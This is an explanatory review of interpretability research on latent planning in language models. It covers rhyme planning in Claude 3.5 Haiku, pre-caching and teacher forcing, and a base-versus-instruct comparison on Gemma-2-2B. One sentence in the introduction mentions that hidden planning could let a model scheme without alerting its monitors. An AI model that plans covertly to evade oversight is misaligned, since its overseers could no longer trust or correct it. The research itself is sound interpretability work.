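# Does instruction tuning create planning in language models or refine what base models already have?

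## Planning, base models and instruction tuning

In research on language models, planning means that a model internally represents a word it has yet to write, and that this representation both leads the model to write the word and shapes the words in between. The alternative is improvisation, in which the model chooses each word only when it reaches it. Since 2025, several research groups have found planning in language models, at least on small tasks such as finishing a rhyme, even though the models learn to predict text one piece at a time.

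Chat models go through a long first phase of training on general text, called pretraining, and then a shorter phase, called post-training, that turns them into assistants. A base model has only been pretrained. Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good responses. It is not obvious whether post-training creates planning or only refines something that base models already have. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give one reason to care about hidden planning: a model that plans without writing the plan down could scheme without alerting the people or programs that monitor it.

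### How a model writes, and how researchers look inside it

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, for every position in the text. Gemma-3-27B, one of Google's open models, has 62 layers, and each state has 5,376 numbers. The layers contain attention heads, which copy information only from earlier positions to later ones, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process information within a single position. Each component adds its output to a running total at its position, called the residual stream. After the final layer, the model converts the residual stream at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

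A model outputs one token at a time, but the procedure doesn't limit its computation to that token. Planning is possible because later positions can read the states at earlier ones. If information about a coming word arises at the end of one line, it stays available while the model writes the next line.

Researchers have several ways to find out what a model's internal states contain. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as the upcoming rhyme, from the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

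A feature is a direction in the activations that tends to represent one concept, such as rabbits or the sound "-ight". Single neurons usually respond to several unrelated things, so researchers find features by training a second network. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero on any given text, and rebuilds the originals from that list. A transcoder works similarly but predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP. Researchers label each feature using the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens it makes more likely. A circuit is a set of features or components, with the connections between them, that produces a given output.

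To learn whether a representation matters, researchers change it and see what the model writes. Steering adds or subtracts a direction. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, steered rhymes by taking a model's average activation at the end of lines in one rhyme family, subtracting the average for another, and adding the difference back in at a single token:

new state = old state + 1.5 × (average for "pain" lines − average for "sick" lines)

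With this vector in place, a line that would have ended in "every trick" headed for "sun and rain" instead.

Activation patching replaces a state in one run with the state from another. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) ran models on two versions of a line, one ending in "fright" and the other in "fear". When they copied the state at the last word from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, the next line was "and hoped that someone would appear".

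### The carrot couplet

The best-known evidence of planning comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked it to complete the rhyming couplet. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

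They trained a transcoder with 30 million features and traced the word "rabbit" back to the features that had promoted it. Important ones were active on the newline token, before the second line began. On that token, features for the closing sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers also traced back from "like", in the middle of the second line, and found the same "rabbit" features, which promoted a group of features that tend to be active just before phrases such as "like a". The planned word influenced the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

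A trace like this is only a hypothesis, because the transcoder copies the model imperfectly. The researchers tested it by intervening in the model itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, Haiku wrote a different line, ending in "a powerful habit". When they injected a feature for "green" from another poem, the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The same steering at any other token had no effect. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and 70% of the lines ended in the injected word. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, the "green" injection gave "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where the earlier words clearly prepare for the last. The result was less natural in a limerick-like line about a bot named Claude, which became "who tried to be helpful and green".

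These interventions are strong evidence that Haiku planned the carrot line, but how often it plans is less clear. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. For the rest, they could not tell whether the transcoder had missed the features or the model had written the lines without planning. Their tracing method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. Maar and colleagues add that outsiders cannot reproduce the work because the model is closed.

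The larger gap in the evidence on where planning comes from is that the experiment did not compare Haiku, a post-trained model, with its base version.

### What counts as planning

The couplet contains two processes that can occur separately. In forward planning, an early representation causes a later word to appear. In backward planning, the model uses that representation to choose the words that lead up to the later word. Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if it does both. Under their definition, after reading *n* tokens, the model must hold a representation of some token or concept *t*. The representation must cause *t* to appear at position *n* + *k*, where *k* is greater than 1, so the next token does not qualify. It must also cause the model to write a context that licenses *t*.

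One of their examples has a model complete "Someone who handles financial records is". If a representation of "accountant" makes the model write "an" rather than "a", the model is planning backward from the noun to the article. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", by contrast, a model might well represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the word "is" would come next whatever the capital, so this would not be backward planning.

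Maar and colleagues use the same two terms more loosely. They define forward planning as forming an early representation that encodes properties of the later word, and apply the causal requirements only to what they call successful planning. In their rhyme experiments, the property is a whole rhyme family. Representing the sound "-ight" is less specific than representing the word "night", and differences like this may explain some of the disagreement about which models plan. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a formal test for individual features.

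Both processes differ from predictability. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read many of the coming numbers from its activations, even though the task needs no planning. Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in many models, but of the 14 they patched, only Gemma-3-27B clearly relied on those activations. The others took the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

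Hidden planning also differs from a plan that the model writes out, such as an outline or a chain of reasoning before an answer. Maar and colleagues call the written kind explicit and the hidden kind implicit. Post-training often teaches models to write out their reasoning, so a tuned model could do better than its base model at tasks that require foresight without any change in its hidden planning.

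### From base model to tuned model

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published every stage of its training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, then "midtraining" on a further 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, and then a stage on long documents. In all three stages, the model learned by predicting the next token. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions of the same sort.

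Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, uses the same next-token objective as pretraining but different training text. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) explains that the model trains on instructions paired with responses, written by people or other models. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model mainly learns to respond to an instruction instead of just continuing the text.

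Preference training adds a different signal, people's preferences among answers. *Large Language Models* (2026) describes two common methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's rankings of answers, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. Direct preference optimization omits the reward model and trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

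Reinforcement learning can also use scores that do not depend on human preferences. The model writes complete answers, a program checks them (for example, by running the code or comparing a sum with the known result), and training makes answers that pass more likely.

Each of these stages changes the same weights, and the checkpoints that developers release as "instruct" or "instruction-tuned" have usually been through more than one. The instruction-tuned models in *Gemma 2* (2024) went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning from human feedback. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training on the outputs of a large tuned "teacher" model, then reinforcement learning with rewards from human feedback, code execution and mathematics problems. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 Instruct went through fine-tuning on written-out reasoning,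 fine-tuning on instructions, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Comparing a base model with its instruct version therefore tests post-training as a whole, and if the instruct version plans better, instruction tuning in the narrow sense may not be the cause.

Separating the effects of each training stage requires a checkpoint from each. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used such checkpoints for two models to study how post-training affects their judgments of whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In both models, the judgments changed during supervised fine-tuning. The same method would apply to planning, though the result might differ.

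A model called "base" may already have been trained on instruction data. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and reasoning traces into Olmo 3's midtraining to prepare the model for later training. Any planning in the base model may therefore come partly from that data.

### Four things tuning might do

Suppose a tuned model plans well on some task and its base model does worse. Tuning might have built a new mechanism, strengthened an existing one, or changed which plan the model chooses when several are possible. Or the planning might already be intact in the base model, and tuning might have changed only when the model uses it. These possibilities predict different things about the base model.

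| What tuning did | Base model's behaviour | Base model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Built a new mechanism | Improvises; fails where improvisation is not enough, however one prompts it | No early representation affects the later word and the words before it |
| Strengthened an old mechanism | Succeeds at the same tasks, but less often | The same features or attention heads act at the same positions, with weaker effects; boosting them helps |
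| Changed which plan is chosen | Writes towards a later word, but often the wrong one | Wrong or competing words are active early; suppressing them can restore the right answer |
| Changed when planning is used | Plans on some prompts and improvises on others; a better prompt closes the gap | The whole mechanism works in some contexts and is inactive in others |

Behaviour alone will rarely decide between the rows, since a lower success rate fits all four. Finding a "rabbit" feature in a base model doesn't help much either. Hanna and Ameisen observe that planning features seem simply to represent the word, in any context. A model that has read about rabbits is therefore likely to have one. It matters more whether the feature becomes active before the word is due, and whether it then affects what the model writes.

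Research on other behaviours gives some idea of what to expect. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined why models go along with a user's stated opinion and found that the base model already has the mechanism. Tuning strengthened the part that carries the opinion, while the part that retrieves the correct answer hardly changed. The ten attention heads that did most to carry the opinion in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116 there, against 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Tuning could also change when a mechanism is used. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites work on an earlier Olmo model in which representations of the instruction select among circuits.

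Many researchers would expect tuning to create little. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Laubrock credits to Zhou and colleagues (2023), a model learns what it knows in pretraining, and post-training mainly teaches it a format and style. But *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Mistral-7B shifted circuits for skills substantially to other components, while circuits for knowledge mostly did not move. A circuit that has moved is not necessarily new, though someone who checked only the old location could easily mistake it for a new one.

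Some cases also fall between creation and refinement. Laubrock tested whether models could judge the truth of statements, including negated ones. Probes could read whether a statement was true almost perfectly from every model, yet several base models did not use this information in their answers until post-training corrected the problem. Something similar could happen with rhymes: a base model might represent "rabbit" at the line break without this affecting the next line, until tuning connected the two. By the causal definition, that base model does not plan, so tuning would have created planning, though mostly from parts the model already had. In such a case, it seems more useful to say which connection changed than to choose between "create" and "refine".

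One practical problem in comparing base and instruction-tuned models is the prompt. A base model has never learned the chat format, so if it fails on a chat-style question, it may not have recognized the task. The sycophancy researchers had to rewrite their prompts as plain text for this reason. They also had to drop the phrase "I believe the answer is", because the convention that "I" refers to the user comes from post-training.

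The other problem is that a sparse autoencoder trained only on a base model learns the directions that the base model uses. If tuning added a new direction, the autoencoder might miss it, and the researchers would conclude that tuning refines planning whether or not that was true.

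## What the training objectives give a model reason to learn

In pretraining, a model does well if it gives a high probability to each next token of real text. This seems to leave no reason to prepare for words further ahead. But the loss, which is the penalty for giving the right token a low probability, is a total over every position in the text, and later positions read the states that the model computed at earlier ones. If something in the state at the end of one line makes the rhyme in the next line easier to predict, training strengthens the weights that produced it. The training signal is a sum over pairs of positions:

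training signal = sum, over all *i* ≤ *j*, of the effect of the computation at position *i* on the loss at position *j*

The terms where *i* = *j* improve the prediction of the immediate next token. The terms where *j* is later than *i* reward preparation.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

A model's state at one position often contains information about text several tokens later. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, proposed two explanations. In the first, pre-caching, the model computes information because it will help predict later tokens, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. In the second, breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and the same information turns out to be useful later.

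To tell the two apart, they trained some models "myopically". A myopic model can still read earlier states, but its training leaves out every term where *j* is later than *i*, so the loss at a later position can't change how the model computes earlier states. The model can still leave breadcrumbs, but its training doesn't reward pre-caching. If it predicts text much worse than a normally trained model, pre-caching matters for prediction.

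The first test used an artificial task that rewards pre-caching. At each position, a small two-layer model read a random number *x*. Usually the right output was *x* itself, but occasionally it was the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small model, so it does better to compute each one as its number arrives. The normally trained models did this, even when the sum came up only 1% of the time and most of the sines were never needed. At that 1% rate, their normalized loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

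The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 64-token passages. The loss was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text. They also trained a model that read the frozen normal model's states at earlier positions and could use all its own computation to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, which suggests that normal GPT-2 loses very little next-token accuracy by preparing for later tokens.

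Pre-caching seemed to matter more in larger models. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia, a family of open models, using sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upwards. They started these runs from normally pretrained checkpoints because training the larger models from scratch would have needed more data. The myopic versions may therefore have kept some pre-caching from their earlier training, so the true gap may be larger.

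The type of text matters too. When Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to multiply, the normal model solved 99% of problems with a four-digit and an eight-digit number, while the myopic model solved 26%. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained tiny models on simple children's stories and found a loss of 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training, a far larger gap than GPT-2's. Part of the difference may come from the method, because their myopic training also stopped later losses from adjusting the weights that prepare earlier states for attention, which Wu and colleagues had allowed. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well on both kinds of model, so simple syntax did not depend on pre-caching.

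Rofin and colleagues identified a third way for a model to acquire features that don't help with the next token, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns because it is useful at one position will also appear at others. For example, a feature for the sound "-ight" might develop because it helps at the end of a rhyming line, and then become active wherever else that sound occurs.

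They then looked for pre-caching in Gemma 2 2B, which was too large to retrain. They removed features one at a time and measured whether this mainly changed the prediction of the next token or of later tokens. They also trained a linear map that used the model's states to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. The features with the most influence on later predictions contributed less to this map than the others. Rofin and colleagues regard this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

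These results are averages over large amounts of text, very little of which rhymes, so a model could plan every couplet with hardly any effect on the average loss. Pre-caching is also broader than planning. The stored sines were useful later, but they did not represent a future output or influence what the model produced before that output.

Planning also doesn't always require pre-caching. A model that represents "accountant" early enough to choose "an" over "a" predicts the next token better, so ordinary next-token training rewards this directly. The "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a better candidate for pre-caching, because they were active at the line break, where they could not have helped much in predicting the next word, "His".

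### Teacher forcing and the path-finding task

Rewarding a model for looking ahead doesn't guarantee that it will learn to do so. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argued that next-token training can fail to teach lookahead even when the task is easy and there is plenty of data. They attributed this failure to teacher forcing, in which the model learns to predict each token from the correct preceding tokens rather than from its own output.

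Their test case is a graph with several separate arms leading out from a central node. The model receives the connections in random order, the central node and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write out the path. A small example with two arms would be:

connections: 9→2, 7→5, 4→9, 1→8, 7→4, 5→1
start: 7, goal: 2
answer: 7, 4, 9, 2

Only the first step is hard. Both 4 and 5 follow 7, and to choose correctly the model has to work back from the goal, 2, to 9 and then to 4. After that, every step has only one possible continuation.

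Under teacher forcing, the model has "7, 4" as input when it learns to predict 9. It can find the connection that starts with 4 and copy the other end, without using the goal. The same trick works for every later node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. Once the model has learned the cheat, predicting the later nodes no longer trains it to work backwards, and only the first step still requires the real solution.

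That one token is hard to learn from because partial progress doesn't improve the model's prediction. The model has to combine several correct backward steps to predict the token, and a procedure with even one wrong step does no better than a guess. Bachmann and Nagarajan show that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to find the right procedure grows exponentially with the number of steps.

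They tested this on two kinds of small model trained from scratch and on GPT-2 Large, which was already pretrained. With 200,000 training examples, the models fitted the training data on most graphs but guessed the first step on new ones. GPT-2 Large's accuracy on short paths was:

| Training method | 2 arms | 5 arms | 10 arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing an arm | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Standard teacher forcing | 48.9% | 19.4% | 10.3% |
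| Teacher forcing, answer written backwards | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Predicting the whole answer without seeing earlier answer tokens | 99.9% | 99.0% | 97.8% |

Writing the answer backwards makes every step easy, so the network can clearly carry them out. The last row is more relevant to planning because the model still had to produce the first step first. Hiding the earlier answer tokens prevented it from using the cheat, and it learned the nodes nearest the goal before the others. But this method was less reliable, failing on longer paths and for nearly all the models trained from scratch.

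Two further checks support the explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first step, the models followed that arm to its end at least 95% of the time on graphs with up to ten arms, whether or not it led to the goal. And when they trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first step, it still guessed. The cheat does harm because once a model can use it to predict the later steps, those steps no longer help the model learn to choose the first one.

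Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with stories. Suppose a hero's friend turns traitor and later proves to be a double agent. The writer must have decided on the ending before describing the betrayal. A model in training sees the betrayal and the later clues before it has to predict the explanation, so it may learn to explain twists without learning to set them up. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

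In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) gives reasons to doubt that it does. Small changes made the path task learnable, and most of them kept teacher forcing and next-token prediction. One change randomly hid or replaced some of the earlier answer tokens. Without the previous node, the model has to trace back over two or three connections, a shorter version of the full problem. On this account, the original task is unusually hard because it offers no easier subproblems to learn from. Frydenlund calls the wider claim about next-token prediction "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". The fixes worked only on small graphs, with at most five arms, and became less effective as the graphs grew.

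There is also direct evidence that next-token training can produce lookahead. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's early computation contained about tokens it would produce later. On one task, this information faded after the next few tokens, but on long path-finding problems it stayed high, including in a model trained only to predict the next token.

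In a couplet, as in the path task, the model sees the earlier words ("His hunger was like a starving") before it has to predict "rabbit", so it can learn to rhyme without planning. But those earlier words are not all-or-nothing choices. A model that expects "rabbit" can give "hunger" and "starving" slightly higher probabilities, and each small improvement lowers the loss. Pretraining therefore seems to reward planning weakly. This would fit Hanna and Ameisen's suggestion that models learn to plan only after they have exhausted simpler ways of reducing their loss.

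### Training on the model's own text

Supervised instruction tuning also uses teacher forcing, so it has the same weakness as pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model usually trains on answers it has just written, which is called on-policy training. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this puts more pressure on a model to plan, because the model's own earlier tokens affect the rest of its answer.

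Their accountant example shows how pretraining differs from on-policy training. If a model in pretraining wrongly favours "a" over "an", it is penalised for that one token. The training text then supplies "an", and the model predicts "accountant" from there. In on-policy training, a model that writes "a" has to continue from "a". It may end up with "a accountant" or have to find another word, and the reward depends on how good the finished answer is. A plan is also more useful in on-policy training because the model writes the later words itself, whereas in pretraining it can only guess what another author intended.

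This argument has limits, because a model that begins with "A" can still answer well with "A bookkeeper," and the better it is at recovering from such early choices, the less it needs to plan. The pressure to plan should be greatest where a poor start is hard to repair, as in a rhyme with few possible endings or a program that must follow a fixed design. It also depends on the training method. Direct preference optimization would add little of this pressure when it uses pairs of answers collected beforehand, as it often does. Hanna and Ameisen raise the idea as a possibility in their conclusion but did not test it.

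*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers some theoretical support, though for a different reason. In its analysis of planning tasks, supervised fine-tuning leads models to rely on which items happened to occur together in the training data. Reinforcement learning does better mainly because the model explores and gets feedback on answers missing from the training data. The simplest form of reinforcement learning also makes the answers less varied. These results concern how well models solve the tasks and don't show whether the better models represent later steps in advance.

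### Reward training with a KL penalty

There is also a mathematical argument that reinforcement learning only refines what a model already does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model that training started with. Without it, as Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, the best strategy would be to give only the highest-scoring answers. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For a given prompt, let *p*(*y*) be the starting model's probability of answer *y*, *q*(*y*) the tuned model's probability and *r*(*y*) the reward. Training tries to maximize

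Σ *q*(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ *q*(*y*) log[*q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*)]

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities *q*(*y*) must add up to 1, which introduces a constant λ (a Lagrange multiplier). Setting the derivative with respect to each *q*(*y*) to zero gives

*r*(*y*) − β (log[*q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*)] + 1) + λ = 0

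and solving for *q*(*y*) gives

*q*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is the total of *p*(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) over all answers. The tuned probability is therefore proportional to the starting probability times exp(reward/β). Korbak and Perez describe this as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose a base model follows a good plan with probability 0.2 and a bad plan with probability 0.8, the good plan earns a reward of 1 and the bad plan 0, and β = 0.5. The good plan's weight is 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48 and the bad plan's is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Dividing by their total, 2.28, gives the good plan a probability of about 0.65.

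A base model that only improvises will occasionally write a well-planned couplet by luck, and under the formula that is enough for tuning to make such couplets common. It therefore doesn't follow that the base model could already plan and that training only made it choose better. An answer with zero starting probability would stay at zero, but language models give nearly every string of tokens some small probability, which a low β can greatly increase. At β = 0.05, the same difference in reward would raise the probability of a one-in-a-million answer to 99.8%.

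The formula also concerns only the probabilities of whole answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives it for a model that can take on any probabilities at all, as if it were a table with an entry for every answer. A real model has to produce those probabilities one token at a time, from weights that it shares across all prompts, and this may require new computation. If *s* is the text so far and *V*(*s*) is the average of exp(reward/β) over the starting model's possible ways of finishing it, the formula for whole answers implies that

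tuned probability of the next token = starting probability × *V*(*s* + token) / *V*(*s*)

The right probability for an early word therefore depends on how the rest of the answer is likely to turn out. If the good and bad plans begin with different words, the tuned model has to write the good plan's first word 65% of the time, long before the answer receives its reward. It might do this by representing the later word, or by learning which openings tend to work on similar prompts. The output probabilities would be the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the formula whether tuning changed the model's internals.

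And since reinforcement learning usually follows instruction tuning, the starting model in the formula is often the instruction-tuned model, not the base model.

Supervised instruction tuning fits the model to a fixed set of responses. With unlimited data and training, the best solution would be to reproduce the distribution of those responses, regardless of the base model's probabilities. If instruction tuning preserves the base model's way of planning, this is probably because training starts from the base model's weights and stops before changing them very much.

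## A direct comparison on programming tasks in Gemma-2-2B

In August 2025, Nainani and colleagues used short Python exercises to compare planning in the base and instruct versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 2 billion parameters and 26 layers. They expected post-training to strengthen planning because it adds objectives that concern several steps or a goal. They concluded that instruction tuning refines planning that the base model already does, rather than creating it. The instruct version had also undergone other post-training, so the comparison tests post-training as a whole.

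### Two criteria for planning

Nainani and colleagues looked for plans among the features of sparse autoencoders. They described each possible location of a plan by a layer *l*, a feature *f* and a position *t* in the text. If the model is about to write the token *y*ₙ and will later write *y*ₘ, a plan for *y*ₘ would be a feature at an earlier position that already represents *y*ₘ and affects the tokens leading up to it.

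They call the representing part future-token encoding. An active feature adds a fixed direction, *W*ₗ[*f*], to the model's activations. The model's unembedding matrix turns its final state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Applying the same matrix directly to *W*ₗ[*f*], a shortcut known as the logit lens, shows which tokens the feature promotes. The feature encodes *y*ₘ if *y*ₘ is among the *K* highest-scoring tokens. In the published examples, *K* is 10.

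They call the causal part precursor influence. To test for it, they subtract α*W*ₗ[*f*] from the residual stream at layer *l* and position *t*, where α sets the strength, and let the model write on. The feature has precursor influence on *y*ₘ if all of the following happen:

- the next token, *y*ₙ, changes
- at least one token between *y*ₙ and *y*ₘ changes
- *y*ₘ no longer appears in the output

The model is planning for *y*ₘ if a single feature meets both criteria at a position before *y*ₙ. It is improvising if a feature encodes *y*ₘ but affects the output only right before *y*ₘ is due.

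In one exercise, the model had to sort a list of school subjects and marks by the mark. The instruct model wrote:

`return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`

The part after the comma makes Python sort by the second item, which has index 1 because Python counts from zero. When the model was about to write the comma, a feature on the word "sorted" already had "1" as its top token. With "1" suppressed, the model closed the bracket and stopped, leaving `return sorted(marks)`, which sorts by subject name and fails the tests. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model wrote the comma because it was planning to write "1" eight tokens later.

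Precursor influence is a weaker requirement than Hanna and Ameisen's backward planning, which requires the representation to produce words that suit the later word. Nainani and colleagues require only that the words change. Their three conditions also overlap. If the model closes the bracket after "marks", the line ends, so the "1" and the tokens between "marks" and the "1" disappear too. A feature could therefore meet all three conditions because it helps to produce the comma for an unrelated reason and happens to have "1" among its top ten tokens.

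Hanna and Ameisen ran two checks on their planning features that would have helped here, but that Nainani and colleagues do not report. First, they repeated their interventions on randomly chosen features. Suppressing these features occasionally made the model's answers worse, but amplifying them did not make the answers better. This suggests that harm from suppression, the only effect in the sorting example, is less specific evidence than improvement from amplification. Second, they amplified planning features while freezing all the others, so that an "accountant" feature could not raise the score of "an" through other features. The effects became much weaker, which means that the feature normally works through other features, such as those that promote "a" or "an".

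### How the search works

Testing every combination of layer, feature and position is impractical. Each of Gemma's 26 layers has about 16,000 features in the autoencoders that Nainani and colleagues used, so a text of 100 tokens would need 26 × 16,000 × 100 tests. They give the product as about 4.2 × 10⁶, but it is about 4.2 × 10⁷, or 42 million. Their published examples are 170 to 310 tokens long and would need even more tests.

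They reduced it in five steps:

1. Find the circuit. For the token *y*ₙ, they look for the smallest set of features and positions that recovers at least 60% of the model's original prediction when everything else is set to zero. They estimate each feature's effect from gradients, which is much cheaper than removing features one at a time. Between 20,000 and 30,000 candidates remain.
2. Filter the circuit. They keep a candidate only if it encodes some token that the model goes on to write. They group candidates that have the same layer, position and later token into clusters, which contain about 50 candidates on average.
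3. Steer the clusters. They subtract all the directions in a cluster at once, at a range of strengths. If the three conditions for precursor influence hold and the output still makes sense, the cluster may be a plan.
4. Search for the earliest moment. They work backwards through the positions where the cluster is active, removing one candidate at a time until the effect is gone. The earliest candidate that can still delete *y*ₘ marks the start of the plan.
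5. Check for improvisation. They test the remaining candidates again with *y*ₘ as the next token. Candidates that affect *y*ₘ only at this point count as improvisation.

The error in the first calculation also affects the reductions they report. They say that finding the circuit reduces the search by a factor of 150, but going from 42 million candidates to between 20,000 and 30,000 is a reduction by a factor of about 1,400 to 2,100. With clusters of 50, the total reduction is closer to a factor of 100,000 than to the 10,000 they give. The correction makes the method look more efficient and doesn't affect any of the results. Even with these reductions, the experiments took 250 hours of GPU time, almost all of it for steering.

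Nainani and colleagues say that the search keeps almost all genuine planning positions, but this is an assumption because they have no set of known plans to check it against. They acknowledge several other assumptions, including that a feature is related to a token if the token is in its top ten, and that subtracting a feature's direction removes the concept. They also found features that passed both tests even though only one of each feature's top ten tokens was related to the program.

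Some of these matches will occur by chance. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens. If each feature's top ten tokens were drawn at random from it, a circuit of 25,000 features would match a program with 20 different later tokens about 20 times (25,000 × 10 × 20 / 256,000). The steering step is supposed to remove such matches. But it tests many clusters at several strengths, and one success is enough, so it needs a control with random features to show how often a meaningless cluster would pass.

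### The "can't say" label

Nainani and colleagues use a third label, "can't say", when a feature passes the tests but there is a simpler explanation. They leave these cases out of all their counts.

One reason for the label is that the token the model may be planning has already appeared earlier in the text. In an exercise about finding tuples (short lists) whose numbers are all divisible by *k*, features for "for" were active when the model was about to write "==". The word "for" came later in the line, and suppressing those features broke the code. But "for" had also appeared on the line above, so the features might have reflected that earlier use instead of a plan to write the word again.

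The other reason is that steering has wrecked the output. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed "-" in one program, the model filled the rest of the output with quotation marks. In another, suppressing an opening bracket produced a long run of "the". In both cases, the later token disappeared along with the rest of the expected code.

These exclusions are sensible, but they limit what the method can find in code, which repeats variable names, brackets and keywords. The method can never count a plan to use a variable that the program has already defined. The remaining plans tend to involve tokens new to the text, such as a particular number or a method name. The exercises with a clear label may therefore not be typical of programming in general.

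### Pass rates on 24 exercises

The exercises came from Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a benchmark of 974 short Python tasks, each with a description and a few tests that a correct program must pass. Gemma-2-2B solved 120 of them when it always chose the most likely token. Nainani and colleagues ran their search on the instruct model's programs for the first 60 exercises it solved. They could label 24 of the 60, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They then gave the base model the same 24 exercises.

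| Label, from the instruct model's program | Instruct model solved | Base model solved |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 13 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Improvisation | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

All six of the base model's failures were on planning exercises. If the failures had nothing to do with the labels and fell at random among the 24 exercises, the first would be a planning exercise with probability 13/24, the next with probability 12/23, and so on:

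13/24 × 12/23 × 11/22 × 10/21 × 9/20 × 8/19 ≈ 0.013

This pattern would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time, so it is probably not an accident. The size of the gap is much less certain. With only 13 exercises, the 95% confidence interval for the base model's pass rate on planning exercises runs from 25% to 81%.

The base model scored perfectly on the improvisation exercises, which shows that it could follow the prompt and write working Python in the required form. Its failures therefore don't come simply from unfamiliarity with instructions.

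But the gap doesn't show where planning comes from, because the base model would do worse whether it had no planning mechanism or used one badly. Nainani and colleagues point out that its seven successes are also ambiguous, since it may have planned on those exercises or solved them without planning.

The choice of exercises also makes the gap look larger. The comparison includes only exercises that the instruct model solved, so that model scores 100% by construction, and any exercise that only the base model could solve is left out. Two equally good models could produce the figures in the table under this rule. Suppose each solves every easy exercise and a random 54% of the hard ones. If we keep only the exercises that the first model solved, it will score 100% on both kinds, while the second will score 100% on the easy ones and 54% on the hard ones. The two versions of Gemma share most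 of their training and probably solve many of the same exercises, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Repeating the comparison on exercises that the base model solved would show how much of the gap selection explains.

That example depends on the planning exercises being harder, and there are reasons to think they were. Nainani and colleagues report that the model switched between planning and improvisation within a program, sometimes from one token to the next, but they don't say how they combined these token-by-token results into one label per exercise. If a single planned token was enough, longer programs had more chances both to receive the planning label and to contain a mistake.

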